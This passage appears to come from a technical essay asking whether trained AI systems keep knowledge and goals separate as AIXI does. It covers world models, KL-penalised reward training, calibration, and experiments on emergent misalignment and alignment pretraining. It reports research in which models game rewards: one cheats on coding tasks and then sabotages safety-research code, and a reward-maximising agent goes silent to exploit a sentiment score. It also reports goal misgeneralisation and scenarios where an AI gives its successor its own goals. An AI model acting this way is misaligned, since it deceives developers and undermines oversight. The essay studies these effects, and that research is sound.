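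In reply, one reader suggested that there might be a general method for moving goals from any model to any other. He considered Taylor's dissatisfaction with the existing proposals very weak evidence that no solution exists. That is fair, but the burden of proof still falls on anyone who claims that an agent can become more intelligent without its goals changing. The existence claim doesn't have this burden, since it allows an agent's goals to change.

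Taylor also worries about "optimization daemons", processes inside an agent that develop their own aims and may take it over. Another reader was confident that an agent could defend itself against them, as an immune system defends a body. This reader argued that none of Taylor's arguments defeat the weak form of the thesis, which claims only existence. An arbitrarily intelligent agent could still optimize any coherent utility function, the reader argued, as long as its model of the world closely matched reality.

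Taylor's reply to a different critic suggests that she need not disagree, since she describes her target as the strong form. She does deny goal-neutrality, but the dispute there is about degree. She thinks the truth is probably "nearly Diagonal", but concedes that her meaning of "nearly" is unclear. The reader who trusted in defences against daemons suspected the angle was more like 60 degrees than 3, and thought working out how often different ways of building agents lead to different final goals was far beyond present technical ability.

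## What corresponds to the predictor and the reward in trained systems

AIXI's definition specifies the predictor and the reward separately. Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well on some measure. These weights encode both the network's knowledge and its goals. Some designs still have a part that clearly corresponds to AIXI's predictor, while in others the reward helps determine what the network learns about the world.

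### Agents that learn a model of their environment

The trained agents most like AIXI learn a "world model", which predicts what would follow from each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) describes a widely used design called Dreamer. It compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action. Separate parts of the network use the code to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Dreamer then trains a policy on futures simulated with this model. The model corresponds to AIXI's mixture, and the learned policy takes the place of AIXI's search.

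Researchers can measure how much the reward shapes the model by blocking the reward's training signal, so that the reward predictor still learns but no longer affects the codes. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports this test for an earlier version of Dreamer on 55 Atari games. Blocking the reward signal lowered performance in 22 games, raised it in 15 and made no difference in 18. Blocking the signal from the images lowered performance in 51 games.

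Hauri and Zenke found something similar in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Their variant of Dreamer predicts a code for the next image instead of the image itself, and it scored 16.2%, close to the original's 14.5%. Without the reward signal the score fell to 12.7%, and without the new prediction task it fell to 3.2%. Prediction therefore contributes much more than reward to building these models, so Dreamer keeps something close to AIXI's split.

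*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that turns an observation into a hidden state and updates this state for each action it considers. From each hidden state, it predicts the next reward, the value (the expected total of future rewards) and the move that its search would choose. Its training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, so MuZero can ignore a decorative background in a video game, which AIXI would try to predict. MuZero still matched a program that was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on 57 Atari games.

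### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be good enough. Planning often works by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. Given a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, the update for state *s* is

*T*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]

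Here *a* is the action that π chooses, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in two rooms. At each step it can brush, which leaves it where it is, or drive into the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for brushing, in either room, and 0 for driving. A faulty model predicts that driving leaves the robot where it was. Both rooms are equally valuable under this reward, so the mistake doesn't affect planning. The faulty model is value equivalent to the true one for every policy and for every function that gives the two rooms the same value.

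Suppose the owner changes the reward to 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen. The robot starts in the hall, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Plan | Brushing pays, true model | Brushing pays, faulty model | Kitchen pays, true model | Kitchen pays, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush forever | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive once, then brush forever | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

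Both models give the right value for each plan under the first reward, but under the second, the faulty model predicts that no plan will earn any reward, so the robot has no reason to leave the hall. Unlike the agent in the red and blue example, it can't pursue its new goal straight away, because it has to learn about the door first.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In the two-room example, adding one function that values the kitchen at 1 and the hall at 0 is enough. They still recommend value equivalence because a network with limited capacity can use it for what planning needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting model as accurate about value even when it is inaccurate about observations.

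MuZero's model depends on its policy as well as its reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the trained model's value predictions with the true values on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that collected the training data. MuZero still works because its search favours the actions its own policy suggests, which are also the ones its model predicts best. But this limits how much planning can improve the policy, even for the reward MuZero was trained on.

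### Language models as predictors

Pretraining a language model looks more like Solomonoff induction. The network predicts each next token of a text, and training lowers its log loss. The loss contains no reward, so a grim text counts the same as a cheerful one. Wyeth and Hutter point out that pretraining is now the main method of training frontier systems, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

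Unlike AIXI's predictor, a language model also predicts actions, because people's writing records what they did. A simple way to build an agent is therefore to ask the model what a successful person would do next, and then do that. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect predictor can produce bad choices when used this way.

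In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. One in eight of them plays three diamonds and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins. So two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although if it started with a diamond, it would play the other two and win.

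AIXI would start with a diamond, because it calculates its own later actions. The imitator instead predicts that a player who starts with a diamond will probably go wrong later. Retraining it on its own winning games corrects this. The chance of a diamond on the first turn rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to the best policy in the limit.

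They also describe a predictor that learns from an expert trader with private information. The expert's purchases always make a profit, so the model learns that buying leads to profit. When it generates a purchase itself, it predicts a profit even though it lacks the expert's information. AIXI avoids this error because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

### Reward training as reweighting

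Reward training usually follows pretraining. Developers score the model's outputs, often with a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, and adjust the model's weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. A model that produced only its highest-scoring output would do best on the score alone, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

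Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this combination. Let π₀(*y*) be the pretrained probability of output *y*, π(*y*) its new probability and *r*(*y*) its reward. The quantity to be maximised is

E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ(*y*) π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

KL is the same kind of divergence that appears in Solomonoff's convergence bound, and β sets how much it costs.

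*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with calculus. The idea is to move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The gain from adding probability to *y* is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), apart from a constant that is the same for every output. If this gain were larger for one output than for another, moving probability towards it would help. At the optimum no move helps, so the gain has the same value, *c*, for all outputs. Solving *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) = *c* for π(*y*) gives

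π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose the pretrained model gives a helpful answer with probability 0.2 and a curt one with probability 0.8. The helpful answer has a reward of 1 and the curt one 0. With β = 0.5, the helpful answer's weight is 0.2 × *e*² = 1.478, and the curt answer's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. With a stricter penalty, β = 1, the helpful answer's probability is 0.40. With β = 0.1, it is 0.9998. An answer with probability 0 in the pretrained model would stay at 0 whatever its reward.

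The formula has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) in place of the evidence. It also seems to restore AIXI's split between prediction and reward, since one factor comes from each. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the result a generalised Bayes update, but notes that current training algorithms only approximate this objective.

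Unlike AIXI's updates, which change its forecast of what it will receive, reward training changes what the model itself produces, so the same network can no longer serve as the original forecast. If 20% of the answers in the pretraining text were helpful, the pretrained model's log loss on them would be 0.72 bits per answer. Training with β = 0.5 would raise it to 1.33 bits, whereas changing AIXI's goal would not make its predictor worse.

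The two factors are also hard to recover from the finished model. Without any reward training, a different pretrained model that already gave the helpful answer 65% of the time would behave identically, much as the two street traders did. Someone who had kept a copy of the pretrained model could work out the difference in reward by comparing it with the finished model. But reward training changes the same weights that hold the knowledge, so the copy would be a separate network. Experiments are needed to find out whether someone can change the goals in those weights without damaging the knowledge.

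### The limits of the penalty

In AIXI, the predictor determines only what the agent expects. Here, because of the penalty, the pretrained model also helps determine which outputs the training favours. Many developers hope this will keep the model's behaviour close to that of the people whose text it learned from.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it may not. They consider a Solomonoff-style predictor that has watched trustworthy people act, and an agent that maximises reward subject to a limit on its divergence from this predictor. For every hypothesis about how these people behave, the predictor also has a slightly longer one, in which they behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then start to maximise reward. Data from before the event can't count against the longer hypothesis, just as nothing on the rug could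 refute the dogmatic robot's fear of hell.

Suppose the addition takes 50 bits. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward has a total divergence of at most about 50 bits, or 35 nats, however long it continues. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.5 units of reward, which an agent gaining 0.01 per step recovers in 350 steps. More data about people hardly helps. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

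They also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A program rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent got more reward the more positive they were. They fixed the agent's divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated this as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The first few empty replies used most of the agent's allowance. Later ones used almost none, because Mixtral itself predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than this agent's 89% of the time. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less reliably, but the model still judged Mixtral's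 teaching better in 85% of the comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues admit that the theory concerns Solomonoff induction rather than real networks, and that the experiment confirms only part of it. The agent did exploit a simple behaviour that the predictor hadn't ruled out, but the experiment didn't test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple. As a remedy, they propose a cautious predictor, though nobody yet knows how to approximate it in practice. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree.

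### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

The systems differ in what they predict, and also in what the reward does.

| System | What it predicts | What the reward does | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Every percept, including the reward | Is the quantity to maximise | Searches all possible futures |
| Dreamer | Images (or codes), reward, end of episode | Trains the policy, and the model to some extent | Follows a policy trained on simulated futures |
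| MuZero | Reward, value, its own moves | Trains the model and the policy | Searches with the learned model |
| Language model | The next token | Changes the pretrained weights | Samples from the network |

AIXI chooses each action to maximise reward, but a trained network needn't represent reward. During training, an algorithm outside the network uses the reward to strengthen the behaviour that produced it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, roughly that animals repeat what has worked before. It adds that language-model agents are usually trained by using the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, not to forecast the results of actions. MuZero is closer to AIXI because it searches for actions that maximise reward, but it relies on its own predictions of reward, which may be wrong.

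The difference matters when two goals earn the same reward throughout training. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner trains in a flat where dirt always collects under the window. A network that heads for dirt and one that heads for windows get identical rewards, so the rewards can't determine which one the training will produce. AIXI would keep both hypotheses about what earns reward. If it reached a clean floor under a window and got no reward, it would drop the hypothesis that windows earn reward. A trained network whose weights no longer change might keep driving to windows.

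Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The classic experiments date from 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right of every level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner, and its reward turned negative.

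These were small networks in simple games. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a related effect in a large language model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The model was rewarded for cheating on programming tasks and learned to do it, and then also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Rewarding the same behaviour therefore led to different dispositions, depending on the instructions the model was given.

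This shows that choosing a reward is not the same as choosing a goal. Armstrong's pairing of goals with reward signals doesn't carry over to trained networks, because a designer who controls the signal may still get a network with a different goal. This doesn't rule out a trained system coming to pursue reward itself, as Cohen argued a capable one would.

### Why broadly competent agents must contain a predictor

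Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a network trained only by reward must still contain a predictor if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see. The rules never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal along with the history and responds with an action. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "reach the hall, then the kitchen", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent needn't be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal of this kind. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out the probability *P* of each transition between states to within

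√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals and see which one it attempts. For example, an observer who wants to know how often a worn switch works could let the agent choose between making it work at most 30 times in 100 tries and making it work more than 30 times. If the agent attempts the second goal, it acts as if more than 30 successes are likelier. The observer can then vary the number to find where the agent's choice changes, and use that to estimate the probability that the switch works.

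For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must be accurate to within about 0.07 when *n* is 1,001. The bound is weaker for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.5 but not for one of 0.001. No useful bound exists for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that chooses perfectly whatever the true probability is, so the probability cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

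They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents managed longer sequences of subgoals.

Here the observer sets the goals and knows the agent is good at achieving them, which is enough to recover what the agent must have learned about the world. With the two street traders, the observer couldn't separate beliefs from goals because both were unknown. The theorem also fits Grimm and colleagues' result that a model that serves more purposes can be wrong in fewer ways.

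However, the theorem shows only that the policy contains this information. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't imply that knowledge and goals occupy separate parts of the network. They left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with a single fixed goal, such as the robot that gets its reward only for brushing, which can do that job perfectly with a model that is wrong about the door.

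## Experiments that change a trained system's goals or its knowledge

If a trained network kept its knowledge as separate from its goals as AIXI does, researchers could change either one without affecting the other. They can test this by training the network towards a new goal and measuring its knowledge, or by teaching it new facts and measuring its goals. A network's goals aren't written in a formula, so researchers use its behaviour as evidence of them, such as its choices in written scenarios. They measure knowledge by exam scores and the accuracy of the network's probabilities.

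A network that fails this test may have shared representations, meaning that the same internal features serve both its knowledge and its goals. In that case, even very careful training couldn't change one alone. But the training may have been imprecise, so failing the test doesn't prove that the two are inseparable. A network may also keep knowledge that no longer shows in its answers, just as a salesman may know which of his products break but praise them all.

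### Reward training and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration using the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answers A to D on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but the version that had also gone through reward training was much less so. Yet the two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams.

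Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer models whose weights are public. To measure calibration error, they sorted the probabilities into ten bins and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For example, if a model is 90% confident in half of its answers but right on 70% of those, and is 50% confident in the other half and right on 50% of those, its calibration error is 0.10.

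| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

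The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of weights. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 3.7 points on average, while the average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19.

Post-training usually combines reward training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so this comparison can't show which of them worsens calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, a close relative of reinforcement learning that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the training objective is the cause.

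Their theory explains why the objective matters. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions and gives the answer it rates more likely a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its log loss is about 1.00 bits per question, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.97. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it tends to remove such errors if the model can easily learn the correction.

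A reward of 1 for each right answer has a different effect. Suppose one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the more likely answer, its expected reward is 0.6. Reward training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 1, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

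On this account, a better estimate might survive somewhere in the network, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked for its confidence that the answer was correct. Across three ways of asking, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message also lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. The model's knowledge of the subject is the same in either case, so part of the overconfidence comes from how it treats its own replies. But asking for confidence explicitly did not remove the problem, since the post-trained models still did worse than the pretrained ones.

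Developers may also be rewarding overconfidence by accident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) attributes this to developers generally not measuring calibration. Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model always does at least as well by guessing. The paper also cites a finding that the networks that score answers during reward training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

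Reward training does not always ruin calibration. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one answer, but the Mistral models did not. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral committed to an answer early and became overconfident. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several answers, and their calibration was about as good as that of the pretrained models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because they were trained differently, but they couldn't check this without access to the companies' training configurations.

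It is less clear whether asking a post-trained model the same question many times recovers good probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so a model that answered "Paris" 35 times would have a confidence of 70%. Post-trained models were often overconfident on this measure. Müller and colleagues used a similar measure on long answers and found it well calibrated. But their tasks were different, and for multiple-choice questions they asked about each option separately.

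Nakkiran and colleagues also found that pretrained models became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. These models had received no reward training, so poor calibration alone does not show that someone has changed a model's goals. The calibration results are better evidence of imprecise training than of shared representations. The usual rewards do not favor accurate reports of uncertainty, and some models stay well calibrated anyway.

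### Whether reward training adds abilities

Reward training could also change what a model is able to do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied models trained on mathematics, programming and questions about images, where a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With one attempt it measures reliability, and with hundreds it shows whether the model can find a correct answer at all.

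Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If reward training then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every model family they tested. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The researchers also read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that a pretrained model had rarely solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, which suggests that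 the model wasn't just guessing.

They also found that pretrained models gave high probability to the solutions that reward-trained models wrote, and concluded that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. This fits the reweighting formula, under which an output with probability 0 in the pretrained model stays at 0.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a practical reason for the limit. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If *r* is the reward for one attempt, *r̄* the average and σ the standard deviation, the attempt's score is

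(*r* − *r̄*)/(σ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. When every attempt fails, every *r* equals *r̄*, so all the scores are 0 and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The problems it can't solve are therefore the ones that teach it least.

Cai and colleagues got around this by showing the model a stronger model's worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, then resuming reward training. They ran three rounds of this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability may have come from the worked solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

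Other studies suggest that reward alone can sometimes add abilities. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that whether it does depends on the task and the model's size. On a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in the pretraining data, reward-trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights both solved problems that the pretrained models could not. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller pretrained model matched its reward-trained version after enough attempts, but the larger one never did.

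*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures that hadn't appeared in training.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Its experiments used invented biographies so that no model could have seen the facts before. The test required models both to recall facts from training and to use facts supplied in the prompt. Models that learned this combined task from example answers scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reward training largely fixed this, but only if the model had already learned the two skills separately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also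 found that the starting model matters a great deal. Raising or lowering the model's probability of producing a target text before reward training strongly affected the outcome.

These experiments don't change only a model's goal, because reward training on mathematics also gives the model practice at mathematics. If Yue and colleagues are right, most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, and reward affects which parts of it the model uses. That would resemble AIXI's separation of prediction from reward, except for the fall in pass@256. Yue and colleagues tried to undo the fall by making the trained model's answers as varied as the original's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems. Some solutions had become harder for it to find, though this doesn't show that the knowledge behind them was gone.

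### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained several language models, including GPT-4o, on answers containing code with security flaws, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational in the prompts.

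The educational version is an important control because it also taught the model to write flawed code, so that skill alone can't explain the broad change. The two versions differed in the apparent reason for writing the code. A teacher may write flawed code for a class on security, but a programmer who slips it into a client's project is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. A network that has learned such patterns from human writing may apply them to its own behaviour.

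This is better evidence for shared representations than the calibration results, because the stated purpose of the code should have made little difference if the training had only disturbed the network at random. It suggests that a model's dispositions are linked to one another, and that the links depend on what the model has learned about people. It doesn't show that the models lost any knowledge.

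The Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere supports this interpretation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that the study's researchers could remove the wider misbehaviour by training the model on documents, similar to pretraining text, that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad. The documents changed what the model had learned about cheating, which changed how rewards for cheating affected the rest of its behaviour. New beliefs cannot change AIXI's goal in this way.

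Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. This finding looks more like imprecise training, since the training didn't single out a disposition that also led to good behaviour elsewhere. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training leads it to play one that fits the new data but may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

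### Pretraining on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a language model behaves. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The baseline used ordinary web text. The second used text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

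They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and wrote documents about similar situations. They wrote no such documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so these show whether the effect extends to unfamiliar situations.

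| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret, especially since there was no rise on the textbook questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

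The difference also persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The baseline made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. However, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to suppress in later training if the model has already learned to represent it. Counting the good and bad examples in a model's pretraining text is therefore not enough to predict its final behaviour.

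It is debatable whether this experiment changed the model's goals only by changing its knowledge. Besides stating facts, the added documents showed an AI choosing between two actions and explained its reasons, which a model could learn as a habit. Removing discussion of AI from the training data comes closer to changing knowledge alone, and it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions.

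The test also mixes knowledge with goals. If someone tells a language model without any post-training that it is an AI assistant, its predictions about what AI assistants do largely determine what it does. A historian can predict Napoleon's invasion of Russia without wanting it, but a model that plays Napoleon will act on its prediction. Knowledge and goals can't be separated here because the same probabilities serve as both forecast and policy, even if nothing went wrong in training.

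Tice and colleagues also measured the abilities of versions of one model that behave differently. They tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks covering factual recall, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The baseline averaged 49%, while the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout its training averaged 45%. A version given these documents only near the end of training averaged 47%. Some individual scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model that received the documents throughout scored 55%, compared with the baseline's 66%.

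These losses are small compared with the change in behaviour, and the new dispositions may not have caused them. Unlike the ordinary text, the added text was not optimised for benchmarks, and in one version the training documents also came in a different order. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't tell how much the scores vary between runs of the same recipe. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than pursuing a goal over many steps.

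### Changing a trait without retraining

The experiments so far changed a network's weights. Persona vectors can change a trait without changing the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which uses the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Someone describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automated process collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the average activation for the responses with the trait minus the average for those without it.

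Adding a positive multiple α of this vector to the activations each time the model runs strengthens the trait, and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers have also made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, one for each end of the scale, and combined them to adjust several traits at once. Tice and colleagues count activation steering among the best current defences against emergent misalignment, whereas their own documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent it.

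The method gives "orthogonal" a literal meaning inside a network. Suppose the persona vector is *v*, and a later part of the network reads some piece of knowledge by measuring the activations along another direction, *w*. Adding α*v* changes that reading by

α(*v* · *w*)

This is zero only if *v* and *w* are at right angles. For example, if *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1), steering with α = 2 leaves the reading unchanged. If *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the reading changes by 1.2, so the model may give a different answer to a question unrelated to the trait. In real networks, later calculations can also mix directions that start out at right angles.

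The success of persona vectors shows that networks represent some traits simply enough for people to adjust them, but not that the adjustment leaves everything else unchanged. The weights still hold the same knowledge after steering, but the model may use it less well. Testing this would require comparing exam scores and calibration at different values of α, because measuring the trait alone doesn't show whether ability has declined.

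### Entanglement and the existence claim

Suppose further experiments showed that every current language model's representations are so thoroughly shared that nobody could change its goals without damaging its knowledge. That result would apply only to changing a network that has already been trained. An agent with a different goal could still have learned that goal and its knowledge together from the beginning, just as a baker can make both rye and wheat loaves but can't turn one into the other. The existence claim requires only that such an agent be possible.

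The models that Tice and colleagues trained have the same architecture and similar exam scores but make very different choices. If their dispositions are entangled with their knowledge, that did not force them all to have the same dispositions. This supports the existence claim only weakly, because the models aren't highly intelligent and their choices may not reflect stable goals.

To produce evidence against the existence claim, researchers would need to find a goal that reduced ability however they trained for it, and the loss would have to grow as networks became more capable. A drop of two to four points on a set of benchmarks, in models that each had a single training run, does not come close to showing this.

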